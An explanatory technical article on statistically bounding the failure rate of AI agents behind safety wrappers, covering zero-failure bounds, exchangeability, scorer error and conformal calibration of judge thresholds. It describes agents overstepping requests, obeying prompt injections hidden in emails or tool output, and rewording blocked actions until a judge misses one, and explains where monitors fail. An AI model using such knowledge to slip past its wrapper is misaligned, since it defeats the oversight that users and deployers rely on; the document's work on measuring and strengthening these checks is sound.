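# Bounding the failure rate of a wrapped AI agent with conformal prediction and statistical model checking

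## Wrapped agents and what a bound on their failure rate says

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a user's goal by acting outside the conversation, for example by sending emails, moving money, editing files or running commands. The agent takes each action through a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. Agents sometimes make calls they should not, such as when they misread a request, do more than the user asked, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email. Many developers therefore place a second program between the agent and its tools. This program, the wrapper, inspects proposed calls and can allow, block or replace them, or escalate them to a person. The wrapped system is the agent and the wrapper running together in an environment.

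For most wrapped systems, nobody can prove that a given safety rule will always hold. But people can run the system many times, count how often it breaks the rule, and use statistics to put an upper limit on the failure rate. The result is a claim such as "fewer than 5% of runs break the rule, at 95% confidence".

Suppose a small firm uses an AI agent to handle email and payments. An episode is one complete run on one task, with up to 20 tool calls. In this episode, the agent has to pay the printer's March invoice and let the printer's accountant know. It proposes a transfer of $480. Before the transfer goes through, the wrapper computes a score for the call, which is higher when a violation looks more likely. If the score exceeds a threshold, the wrapper blocks the call and returns a refusal to the agent, which may then try something else. Otherwise the wrapper allows the transfer. The agent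 then proposes the email, and the wrapper scores that too. Only executed actions can be violations, so a blocked attempt to overpay doesn't count. The failure rate is the probability that an episode from a stated population contains at least one violation.

The literature has several words for wrappers. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines a gate as a program that allows, blocks or replaces each action before it takes effect. A shield is a gate around a learned policy. Work on shields usually assumes a finite model of the environment and a safety condition that a program can check exactly. A monitor may do no more than raise an alarm. The term comes from runtime verification, which *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) describes as checking an execution against a specification while the system runs.

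### Exact rules and judged rules

Ray's running example is also an email-and-payments assistant, and one of its rules caps the total that the assistant may transfer to any recipient in a day. A short program can check this. It keeps a running total for each recipient and day, adds the proposed amount, and blocks the call if the sum exceeds the cap. If the clock can be trusted and every transfer passes through the gate, the total never exceeds the cap, so there is no failure rate to estimate. Ray proves a general version of this result for rules whose breach always shows up after finitely many actions. It does not cover rules such as "a confirmation eventually follows every payment", which no gate can enforce because the payment has already gone through when the confirmation fails to appear.

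Commercial wrappers already work like this. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announces a service that runs outside the agent's code and checks each tool request against written policies. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) builds its gates from small Python tests on a call's arguments and the state of the database. An exact check can still encode the wrong rule. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the example requirement is that refunds be "$500 or less", but the code permits only amounts below 500, so it denies a refund of exactly $500. This error blocks an allowed refund, but an error in the other direction would let the same violation through every time.

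Another of Ray's rules is never to email personal data to someone who is not on the approved list. A program can look up the recipient and recognise a card number, but it has much more trouble recognising that "the ground-floor room again for Mr Hale, because of the hip" discloses personal data. In practice, another language model usually acts as the judge. The judge's miss rate is the probability that it allows an action, given that the action is a violation, and its false-block rate is the probability that it blocks an action, given that the action is compliant. Moving the judge's threshold lowers one rate and raises the other.

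Ray had 23 of these judges score the same 132 instructions, of which 97 were ordinary tasks and 35 were the goals of attacks. The judges' area under the curve, which is the probability that a judge scores a random violation above a random compliant item, ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The judges saw bare instructions without the context of a real tool call, so the figures show that they discriminate imperfectly but show little about any particular deployment.

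A better model would not fix all of this, because the judge sometimes lacks the information it needs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that cleans and rebuilds a software project. The same command text can delete leftover build files in one workspace and the source code and its history in another. The paper's system therefore runs each command in a sandbox and shows the judge what happened. On 682 benchmark tasks, harm occurred in 19.7% with no wrapper, in 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems, and in 6.7% with the paper's system.

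Passing the hard cases to a person does not remove the problem either, because people also miss dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which each of 1,053 paid testers saw one clearly dangerous command among a coding agent's permission prompts. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, while auto mode, the company's automated wrapper, blocked 937 of them. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless.

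Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a wrapper that combines both sorts of rule. Fixed rules let low-risk calls through, and a language model judges the rest before they run. In the company's first tests, the wrapper blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had correctly classified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it, which no program can look up.

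### The zero-failure bound

A miss rate is a property of the judge, but the firm with the assistant cares more about the failure rate of the whole system, which also depends on how often the agent proposes violations. The simplest way to bound that rate is to run some episodes and hope to see no violations.

Let p be the unknown failure rate and n the number of test episodes, chosen in advance. Each episode is clean with probability 1 − p. If the episodes are independent, all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. Now pick a small number δ, say 0.05, as the tolerated chance of a wrong conclusion. Any value of p for which

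(1 − p)^n ≤ δ

would have made a clean test an unlikely event, with probability δ at most. So after a clean test, rule out every such value. What remains is

p < 1 − δ^(1/n).

With δ = 0.05 and n = 59, the right-hand side is 0.0495, which supports the claim "below 5%" at 95% confidence. Fifty-eight episodes are not quite enough, since 0.95^58 is 0.0510 while 0.95^59 is 0.0485. Solving for n gives n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), which manufacturing engineers call the success run theorem. The trade magazine Quality Digest also gets 59 for this case. Because ln 0.05 is close to −3, the number of clean episodes needed at 95% confidence is roughly 3/p. The claim "below 1%" takes 299 clean episodes, and "below 0.1%" takes 2,995.

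The 95% describes the procedure. If many firms had assistants with a true failure rate of exactly 5%, and each firm ran 59 episodes, about 4.9% of the firms would see no violation and wrongly announce a rate below 5%. If the true rate were higher, fewer firms would make this mistake. The 95% is not the probability that one particular assistant has a rate below 5%, which nobody can compute without first assuming something about how failure rates vary between assistants.

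The bound also does not guarantee that episode 60 will be free of violations. An assistant with a failure rate of 4% has a 9% chance of passing the test. Its failure rate is within the announced bound, but at 1,000 episodes a day it produces about 40 violations daily. Good systems also often fail the test. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has a 45% chance of at least one violation in 59 episodes. The firm then needs the general binomial interval, which allows for observed failures. It cannot repeat the test until it gets a clean batch, because the derivation gives δ as the risk for one test.

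Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) use "guarantee" in this sense in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, to mean a bound on a probability rather than a deterministic proof. They note that a wrapper's verdict on a single input is yes or no, and that the probability is over a population of inputs.

A bound on an agent's failure rate applies only to the population of tasks sampled in the test, which is the part of the claim readers most easily overlook. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests. The wrapper missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%), compared with Anthropic's figure of 17%. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workload and see no contradiction. Both figures can be right, but neither is the wrapper's miss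 rate for every workload. Anthropic similarly warns that a later figure of 7%, from adversarial tests, "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic". For the firm's assistant, 59 clean episodes on routine invoices support a claim only about routine invoices, and that claim may no longer hold if the tasks change after the test.

### Independence and exchangeability

The derivation multiplied probabilities, which requires the episodes to be independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for the others. The firm can arrange this by drawing each test task at random from last year's log, putting the task back before the next draw, and starting every episode from a fresh copy of the mailbox and the accounts.

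Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independent sampling from one distribution. It requires only that the joint distribution of the data stay the same when the data are reordered. Independent draws from one distribution always satisfy this, but exchangeable data can be dependent. Suppose the assistant receives three archived emails in random order, and exactly one contains personal data. That email is equally likely to come first, second or last, so the sequence is exchangeable. The sequence is not independent, because once that email has appeared, the remaining ones cannot contain personal data.

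An assistant with a lasting memory can break both conditions. Suppose each episode carries a 1% chance that the assistant stores an attacker's instruction, and once it does, that episode and every later one contain a violation. For the first two episodes, the probability of a clean episode followed by a violation is 0.99 × 0.01, or 0.99%, while the probability of the reverse order is zero. The order of outcomes therefore matters, and the first outcome changes the probability of the second.

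Dependence between trials can make a test look much stronger than it is. In an evaluation Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. With n = 720, the formula gives a bound of 0.42%. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each, and ten runs of one scenario may well have the same outcome. Counting each scenario as a single trial gives a bound of 4.1%. Even that bound assumes the 72 scenarios are a random sample, but they were attacks tuned to an earlier Claude model. Ji and colleagues resampled whole prompts to compute their interval, because the actions within one prompt depend on each other. Likewise, 20 tool calls in one of the assistant's episodes should not be counted as 20 episodes. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating bounds from dependent traces as an open problem.

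### Marginal and high-probability guarantees

The zero-failure bound is a high-probability guarantee, meaning it holds for all but a stated fraction, δ, of the data sets the tester might have drawn. Many results about wrappers have a different form. Ray's certificate, for instance, holds "marginally over deployment episodes and the calibration draw". A marginal guarantee describes an average over both the new case and the calibration draw, which is the labelled sample used to set the threshold.

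The difference matters to anyone who owns only one wrapper. Suppose 100 firms each collect their own calibration data and set their own threshold, under a marginal guarantee that the miss rate is at most 5%. Ninety of the wrappers might miss 2% of violations and ten might miss 32%. The guarantee still holds because the average is exactly 5%, but ten firms have a bad wrapper without knowing it. A guarantee that the miss rate stays below 5% for at least 95% of calibration sets would rule out this outcome as a long-run pattern. But it would allow up to 5% of the wrappers to miss every violation, and the average could then exceed 5%. So neither guarantee implies the other at the same numerical level.

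Conformal calibration uses the ranks of scores on labelled data to set the wrapper's threshold so that the miss rate stays under a target. This does not determine how the whole system behaves, because a block changes what the agent does next. When Ray ran 389 tasks with and without one gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 succeeded only with it. Statistical model checking runs complete episodes of the assembled system to estimate or test the probability that a formally stated property holds. The 59-episode test is a small example. The number of episodes needed grows as the target rate falls, and a bound of one in a million at 95% confidence would take about three million episodes without a failure. Rare-event simulation is for rates that low. It makes failures more frequent in simulation and then corrects the estimate for the change, which requires a simulator close enough to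 the real system for the estimate to apply there.

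## Defining the failure, the trial and the population

The 59-episode test relied on someone being able to tell whether a finished episode contained a violation. Before running any episodes, the firm has to decide what counts as a violation, how long an episode can last, what counts as one trial, and which tasks to sample. These choices can affect the result more than the wrapper does.

### The rule and the horizon

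Ray describes a run by the sequence of actions that took effect. An episode is unsafe if some opening part of that sequence breaks the rule. For example, under the rule "Never email personal data to someone off the approved list", an episode becomes unsafe at the first such email, and a later apology doesn't make it safe. With a horizon added, the rule becomes "no such email within 20 steps", which every finished episode either satisfies or violates.

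A horizon also lets the firm measure rules that no gate can enforce. For example, the rule "a confirmation eventually follows every payment" becomes "a confirmation follows every payment before the episode ends", which anyone can check in a finished log.

People can still disagree about whether an episode broke the rule. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* uses tau2-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves airline or shop customers under a written policy. Two people labelled 120 episodes for policy compliance and agreed on 65% of them. They then decided to judge only the final state, ignoring any misstep the agent had corrected, and labelled the episodes again. Agreement rose to 74%, and both found more episodes compliant. Judging only the final state may suit a booking that the agent can restore, but it doesn't suit an email assistant, because it can't unsend an email. Yu, Kim and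 Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, found that 66.3% of an unwrapped agent's state-changing calls broke the airline policy on a strict reading of its clause about customer confirmation, and 36.8% did on a more permissive reading.

The firm also has to define a step. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the wrapper returns feedback after a block and the agent proposes again, up to three times from the same state. Twenty executed steps could involve 60 proposals, and the judge can miss a violation in any of them. Suppose the agent words a forbidden email three ways, and the judge misses each version independently with probability 10%. One version gets through with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. The firm therefore applies its limit of 20 to proposals, including blocked ones.

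### The unit of trial and the population

The firm could count actions, episodes or user-days. Counting actions gives the most data, but the wrapper changes how many actions there are. Yu and colleagues built a gate by compiling the airline's written policy into checks on each call. Without the gate, the agent made 353 state-changing calls, 234 of which broke the policy. With the gate, it made 116, 3 of which broke it. The number of violations fell 78-fold, but the rate per call fell only 26-fold, from 66.3% to 2.6%. With a different model as the agent, the gate cut the calls from 413 to 28, 2 of which broke the policy. That rate, 7.1% per call, is higher than 2.6% even though there were fewer violations. A rate per episode avoids this problem because the firm fixes the number of episodes.

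A user-day is a better trial than an episode when harm builds up across episodes. Suppose the agent emails the caterer in one episode that Mr Hale has room 4, and in another, an hour later, that the guest in room 4 has a bad hip. Together the emails disclose a named person's health, though neither does alone. Converting failure rates between the two units requires assumptions. If a user starts five episodes a day and each fails independently with probability 1%, then 4.9% of user-days contain a failure. The firm counts episodes because its rule concerns single emails and every episode starts from a fresh copy of the mailbox.

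The population matters at least as much. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, unwrapped agents changed a customer's records when they should have refused in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of shop episodes. The overall rate was 11.1% because the experiment had 300 airline episodes and 240 shop episodes. For a company with 90% shop requests and 10% airline requests, the rate would be about 2.7%. In Ray's reruns of an agent under attack, 25 of 105 attacks succeeded on tasks in a chat workspace, and none of 560 succeeded on office tasks.

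Changing the agent changes the result too. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) replays one set of rules, which check whether a customer qualifies for a change, on the unwrapped episodes of two models. The rules fire in 24 of 100 episodes for one model and in 7 of 200 for the other. The second model mostly made mistakes that these rules cannot detect, such as booking the wrong flight for a customer who did qualify. A bound for one agent therefore doesn't apply to its replacement, even behind the same wrapper. The firm should record the model, the wrapper, the threshold and the log it draws tasks from. If last year's log contains hardly any attacks, the firm needs a separate set of attack tasks and a separate bound for them.

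### From the miss rate to the failure rate

Suppose the firm knows its judge's miss rate and would like to work out the failure rate without running whole episodes. Let q be the probability that a proposed call is a violation, β the miss rate, and H the number of proposals in an episode. A proposal becomes an executed violation with probability qβ. If every step is a fresh, independent draw, the episode stays clean with probability (1 − qβ)^H, so the failure rate is

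1 − (1 − qβ)^H.

With q = 2%, β = 10% and H = 20, this is 1 − 0.998^20, or 3.9%. Ray proves the formula assuming that violations arrive independently at a constant rate, the judge's information is independent from step to step, the threshold stays fixed, and a block does not affect later proposals.

The union bound needs much less. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, however the events depend on each other. So

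failure rate ≤ Hqβ,

which is 4.0% for the same numbers. If q and β vary from step to step, the bound is the sum of the 20 separate products.

The two answers nearly agree here, but the true rate can be far below both. Suppose attackers take over one episode in 50, every call in that episode is a violation, and no other episode contains any. Then q is still 2%. If the judge's misses are independent, an attacked episode fails with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, and the overall failure rate is 1.8%. If the judge makes the same decision on all 20 calls, only 10% of attacked episodes fail, and the overall rate is 0.2%.

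Dependence can also push the true failure rate above the value the product formula gives. With qβ = 5%, the formula gives 64%. If every episode contains exactly one executed violation, at a random step, each step still has a 5% chance of a violation, but every episode fails. The union bound correctly gives 100% in this case.

Often the firm will know β but not q. It can then cautiously set q = 1, which gives a bound of Hβ. Ray's calibrated certificate does this, setting the target miss rate at the episode target divided by H. For a failure rate of at most 5% over 20 steps, the miss rate must not exceed 0.25%. If the firm knew that q was at most 2%, the miss rate could be 50 times higher, at 12.5%. Here q must be the rate at which the agent proposes violations while the wrapper is running. The union bound holds under any dependence between steps, but it fails if q comes from logs of the unwrapped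 agent and the wrapped agent proposes violations more often.

### Why the complete loop has to run

Ray proves with a small example that logs of the unwrapped agent may not be enough to determine the wrapped agent's failure rate. In a version of the example with numbers added, two assistants, A and B, each make two calls per episode. The first call is a violation with probability 10%, and the judge gives every call the same score. If the first call goes through, the second is always compliant. Without a wrapper, the first call always goes through, so A and B produce logs with the same distribution, and the judge has the same error rates on both.

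Suppose a wrapper blocks the first call and allows the second. After the block, A proposes something compliant. B tries another way to get the same result, and half the time its new proposal is a violation. A's failure rate is then zero, but B's is 50%, higher than the 10% it had without the wrapper. Collecting more unwrapped logs would not help distinguish A from B, because none of those logs contains a block.

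Ray states his result as the average number of compliant calls the wrapper must block per episode to prevent all failures. This average is 0.9 with A, where the wrapper only has to block the first call, and 1.4 with B, where it has to block the second call as well. The unwrapped logs and the judge's error rates are not enough to determine which average applies.

To see what blocking does in practice, Ray ran a small open model on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, chat and office tasks with attacks hidden in the data that tools return. Each condition had 949 episodes. The two gates used different judges and thresholds.

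| Condition | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Lighter gate | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| Heavier gate | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The heavier gate's effect on attacks is far larger than chance would produce, but the lighter gate's effect is not statistically significant after adjusting for task type (p = 0.09).

The 5 attacks mentioned earlier that succeeded only with a gate involved the heavier gate. They came from a second run, on the 389 episodes of the three task types where attacks had ever succeeded. For the lighter gate, 22 attacks succeeded only with it and 29 only without it.

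Ray attributes these attacks to the gates, but some of them may be noise. Attacks on the unwrapped agent succeeded in 45 of these 389 episodes in the first run and 38 in the second, so at least seven episodes changed their outcome with no gate involved. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* reports a similar check on 50 airline tasks, comparing the benchmark's own agent with the same agent inside a switched-off wrapper. Seven tasks succeeded only without the wrapper and seven only with it. Comparing two unwrapped runs of Ray's agent episode by episode would show how many of the 5 and the 22 noise could explain. His two-assistant example doesn't depend on the reruns.

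Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, give better evidence of the size of the effect. They recorded 7,200 episodes of an unwrapped coding agent in a sandbox and used the log to estimate the share of episodes that would be harmful under each of two gates that refuse risky calls and let the agent try again. The log contained no record of what the agent would do after a refusal, so they computed bounds from the best and worst cases. The bounds were 24.4% to 34.5% for one gate and 10.0% to 45.1% for the other. Live runs gave 28.8% and 16.5%. Treating every refusal as the end of the episode would have given 24.5% and 10.0%, both too low. With a declared limit of 25%, the first gate would have passed under that assumption, but it failed in the live runs.

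Zhao and colleagues also got close to the live figures by rerunning only the episodes that a gate would have interrupted, starting from sandbox states they had saved before each high-scoring call. The estimates were 27.9% and 15.8%. With the log already collected, this took half as many agent calls as a live test large enough to reach the same decisions.

A gate that ends the episode at the first block is easier to assess from logs, because there is no later behaviour to predict. The log must record when the harm occurred. If the gate would have stopped the episode at step 3, harm at step 1 counts but harm at step 4 does not. On 300 episodes, Zhao and colleagues could certify a harm rate of at most 6.4% with this timing, compared with at most 15.9% without it. The calculation also assumes that adding the gate does not change the agent's behaviour before the block. When they mentioned the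 gate in the agent's prompt, the agent gave up in 181 of 400 episodes, more often than predicted from logs of episodes without the mention. The firm should therefore test with the same prompt it will deploy.

It is not clear why a refusal would make an agent behave worse. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests that refusals are rare in training data, so a refusal puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it makes more mistakes. Those mistakes could lead to even less familiar situations, and their number could then grow with the square of the episode's length. This is a hypothesis, and the survey found no study that had tested it.

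### Errors in scoring

After the complete loop runs, a scorer, which can be a person or a program, has to check the episodes for violations. Let s be the scorer's sensitivity, the probability that it flags an episode that contains a violation. If the true failure rate is p and the scorer raises no false alarms, it flags episodes at a rate of sp. An upper bound u on that rate therefore gives an upper bound of u/s on the failure rate.

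For 59 episodes with none flagged, u is 4.95%. If the scorer detects only half of all failures, the upper bound on the true failure rate doubles to 9.9%. To bring that bound below 5%, the firm needs u to be below 2.5%, which takes 119 episodes with none flagged.

With false alarms, the relation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) becomes

flagged rate = sp + f(1 − p),

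where f is the probability that the scorer flags a clean episode. The extra term is never negative, so u/s is still a valid bound, though a looser one. Solving for p gives (flagged rate − f)/(s − f), an estimate that removes the false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction with both error rates estimated from human-labelled examples. It becomes unstable when s − f is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out.

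Language models can be poor scorers. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* contains 11 episodes in which human labellers confirmed that the agent had made a forbidden change. Smaller judges wrongly passed between 9 and 11 of them, with or without the policy. The strongest judge passed 6 without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of 55 fully correct episodes. These counts give an s − f of about 0.27, so the correction multiplies any error in the flagged rate by almost four.

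A simple program that checked for changes where there should have been none also caught all 11, partly because only episodes with an unexpected change could be among the 11. The program caught 24 of the 53 episodes in which the labellers found some wrong decision about whether or how to change the records. So the firm has to measure s for the violation named in its own rule.

It also has to allow for uncertainty in s. Suppose the scorer catches 11 out of 11 known violations. If these are independent, applying the zero-failure formula to the scorer's misses shows only that s is above 76%, at 95% confidence. Dividing 4.95% by 0.76 gives 6.5%. The 4.95% and 76% bounds each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the result holds at 90% confidence.

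If s is close to zero, a test with no recorded failures is almost no evidence of a low failure rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), for example, describes a food-ordering agent whose automatic check flagged none of 100 test conversations. Taken at face value, that result supports a failure rate below 3%, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded condition. The company also had a language-model judge that often noted the defects in writing, but nobody had connected its notes to the check. The example covers only one small company's system, and the reviewers counted defects rather than faulty conversations, so their count doesn't give a failure rate.

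The firm could easily build a scorer with the same flaw by reusing the wrapper's judge. That judge has already allowed every violation that executes. If the scorer uses the same model, threshold and input, and gives the same verdict each time, it will allow them all too, so s is zero. A different model helps only if it catches violations that the wrapper's judge misses. The firm should therefore measure s on violations that got past the wrapper, which are harder to collect than violations in general.

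### Why the false-block rate belongs beside the failure rate

A wrapper that blocks every call has a failure rate of zero but is useless. The firm therefore has to report the false-block rate too, so that readers can distinguish such a wrapper from one that recognises violations. For example, Ray's heavier gate blocked 85% of calls on the office tasks, where no attack succeeded in any condition, and cut the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%.

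A false-block rate per call also understates how often users notice false blocks. If errors are independent, the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured on ordinary calls gives an episode of 20 compliant calls a 7.7% chance of at least one false block. Some of these blocks delay the task by a few seconds and others prevent its completion, so the firm should also report the share of tasks completed.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* shows how a gate's false block can end a task. The model that checked each change read only the first 800 characters of each recent message. In one shop episode, the order's status came at character 950, so the checker could not confirm it and rejected a legitimate change five times. The gate then ended the episode. In another, the agent gave up after three wrongful rejections, and the log recorded a completed episode with no final block. A count of final blocks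 would have missed this second failure, so the firm needs to record every rejected proposal.

A rule that blocks an attack sometimes blocks a legitimate task too. Yu and colleagues tested their gate on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where it cut successful attacks from 46.5% to zero. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, although with only 16 tasks this drop could be chance. One rule allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or had paid before. In one task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the right account number appeared only in the bill, so the gate refused both the attacker's account and the real one. The firm's assistant would likewise be unable to pay the first invoice from a new printer.

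## Setting a wrapper's threshold by conformal calibration

The firm's judge gives every outgoing email a score from 0 to 100, and the firm has to choose the score at which the wrapper starts to block. The firm can have people label some past emails, see what scores the violations received, and set the threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. It needs the labels because a language model's score of 70 doesn't mean a 70% chance of a violation. Conformal calibration is a rule for choosing the threshold from the scores of the labelled violations. If the labelled violations and the future ones are exchangeable, the rule keeps the average miss rate below a target that the firm picks, however good or bad the judge is.

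### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s onwards, as a way to give any predictor a reliable error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction, with a classifier that returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Suppose the firm's assistant also sorts incoming emails into invoices, bookings, complaints and advertisements. For each email, the firm wants a set of labels that contains the right one at least 90% of the time, so the tolerated error rate α is 10%. The procedure has four steps:

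1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is higher when label y fits email x less well, such as one minus the classifier's probability for y.
2. Take n emails with known labels that played no part in training the classifier, and compute each email's score with its true label.
3. Sort these scores and let c be the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 10%, c is the 90th smallest.
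4. For each new email, return every label whose score is at most c.

Suppose c is 0.8, and the classifier gives a new email a 60% probability of being an invoice, 30% a booking, 9% a complaint and 1% an advertisement. The scores are 0.40, 0.70, 0.91 and 0.99, so the set contains "invoice" and "booking".

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. The set contains the right label exactly when the new email's score with its true label is at most c, the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. If the 100 emails are exchangeable, the new email's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (lowest) to 100 among all 100 scores. It is at most c exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. For other values of n and α, the probability is k/(n + 1), where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. This is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties between scores can only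 raise this probability.

This argument holds for any classifier. If the scores were random noise, the sets would still contain the right label 90% of the time, but only because they would contain most of the labels. As Angelopoulos and Bates put it, the guarantee always holds, but the score function determines how useful the sets are. Too little calibration data also makes the sets larger. With eight calibration emails, step 3 sets c to the ninth smallest of eight scores. No such score exists, so c is infinite and every set contains all four labels.

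### Limiting the miss rate

A wrapper only has to allow or block, and the error the firm most wants to limit is allowing a violation. It therefore calibrates on violations alone. Suppose the wrapper blocks every call with a score of t or higher, and let m be the number of labelled violations with scores below t, which it would have allowed. The firm picks the highest t for which

(m + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

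where n is the number of labelled violations. The probability that the wrapper allows a new violation is then at most α. This is a marginal guarantee, so it averages over calibration sets as well as over new violations.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, prove a more general result. It covers any loss that has a maximum B and never rises as the setting gets stricter. Their rule picks the most lenient setting for which

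n/(n + 1) × (average loss on the calibration set) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The wrapper's loss is 1 if it allows a violation and 0 if it blocks one, so B is 1 and the rule reduces to the one above. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that conformal risk control and split conformal prediction are the same procedure for this kind of loss.

The extra 1/(n + 1) accounts for the new violation, whose score the firm doesn't know. If the firm could see all n + 1 scores, it could pick the highest threshold that misses at most a fraction α of the violations. The new violation is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so this threshold would miss it with probability at most α. Since the firm can't see the new score, it counts the new violation as a miss in advance. This gives the same threshold or a lower one, and a lower threshold blocks every violation that a higher one would block.

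Leaving this term out can nearly double the miss rate. With 20 labelled violations and a 5% target, one miss looks acceptable, because 1/20 is exactly 5%. The threshold would then be the second-lowest of the 20 scores, and a new violation scores below it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. With the term included, no misses are acceptable, so the threshold is the lowest score and the probability is 1/21, or 4.8%.

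The correction makes the rule only slightly stricter when there is plenty of data. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their rule on a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut. The loss was the fraction of a polyp's pixels that the model missed. With a 10% target and 1,000 calibration images, the average loss over 1,000 random splits of the data was 9.87%.

For a wrapper, the assumption that needs the most care is that the labelled violations are exchangeable with those the agent will propose in deployment. If staff invent violations for the calibration set, these may be more obvious than real ones, in which case the guarantee would not cover real ones. Violations the agent proposes after a block may also differ from those in a log recorded without the wrapper. Real violations are slow to collect. If 2% of calls are violations, finding 19 means labelling about 950 calls.

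### How many labelled violations the firm needs

Even with no misses, the rule requires 1/(n + 1) to be at most α, so a 5% target requires at least 19 violations. With 18, the left-hand side is at least 1/19, or 5.3%, so no threshold passes and the wrapper has to block every call. The guarantee still holds, since a wrapper that blocks everything misses nothing, but the assistant can't do any work.

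With exactly 19 violations, the threshold is the lowest of their scores, and the miss rate averages 5% over calibration sets. The firm has only one calibration set, though, and its miss rate may be higher. The wrapper misses more than 10% of violations only if all 19 labelled ones score above the 10th percentile of scores for all violations, which has probability 0.9^19, or 13.5%. By the same reasoning, the miss rate exceeds 5% with probability 0.95^19, or 38%.

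More data makes large errors rarer. If there are no ties, the probability that the true miss rate exceeds some rate r is the probability of seeing at most m misses in n independent trials that each miss with probability r. With 99 violations and a 5% target, the rule allows four misses, and the chance of a true miss rate above 10% falls to 2.5%. But the chance of a true miss rate above 5% is 44%, slightly more than with 19 violations. The rule is designed for an average miss rate of 5%, so with a large calibration set the firm's miss rate will be close to 5%, and about as likely to be just above it as below.

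To be 95% confident that its own wrapper misses at most 5% of violations, a firm needs 59 violations with no misses, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound. Although a firm normally shouldn't choose a threshold and test it on the same data, it can here because the calculation already allows for the choice. If the threshold is the lowest of the 59 scores, the miss rate exceeds 5% only if all 59 violations score above the 5th percentile of all violation scores, which has a probability of 0.95^59, or 4.8%. The table shows how many misses each kind of guarantee allows at a 5% target.

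| Labelled violations | Misses allowed, average guarantee | Misses allowed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | no threshold passes |
| 59 | 2 | 0 |
| 93 | 3 | 1 |
| 124 | 5 | 2 |

*Learn then Test* (2021) gives a more general way to get high-probability guarantees. It treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. In one version, the firm lists the candidates in advance, starting with the strictest. For each one, it calculates the probability of seeing so few misses if the true miss rate were 5%. If that probability is at most 5%, the threshold passes and the firm tries the next. The firm stops at the first threshold that fails and uses the last one that passed.

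Suppose the firm has 124 labelled violations and lists thresholds of 20, 30 and 40. At 20 the wrapper misses none, which would have a probability of 0.2% if the true miss rate were 5%. At 30 it misses two, and the probability of two or fewer is 4.95%. At 40 it misses three, and the probability of three or fewer is 12.8%. That is above 5%, so 40 fails and the firm uses 30. The firm makes a mistake only if it passes a threshold whose true miss rate is above 5%. To do that, it has to pass the first such threshold on the list, and the chance of this is at most 5%, however long the list is. The argument does not require the miss rate to rise with the threshold.

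### From single calls to whole episodes

The firm's target applies to episodes, which have up to 20 calls each. Ray's certificate divides that target by the number of calls, so a 1% target for episodes becomes a 0.05% target for the miss rate. Calibrating to 0.05% requires at least 1,999 labelled violations. If 2% of calls are violations, the firm would have to label about 100,000 calls.

Dividing the target among the calls is only slightly stricter than necessary if every call is a violation. Ray simulated such episodes with 20 calls and a 5% target, and 4.86% of them failed. In ordinary traffic most calls are compliant, so the divided target is far stricter than necessary.

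Ray also proves a version that calibrates on whole episodes. The loss is 1 if the wrapper would allow at least one violation during the episode, which depends only on the episode's lowest-scoring violation. The firm needs (failed episodes + 1)/(n + 1) to be at most 1%, so 99 episodes are enough if none fails. These are ordinary episodes, and most will contain no violation.

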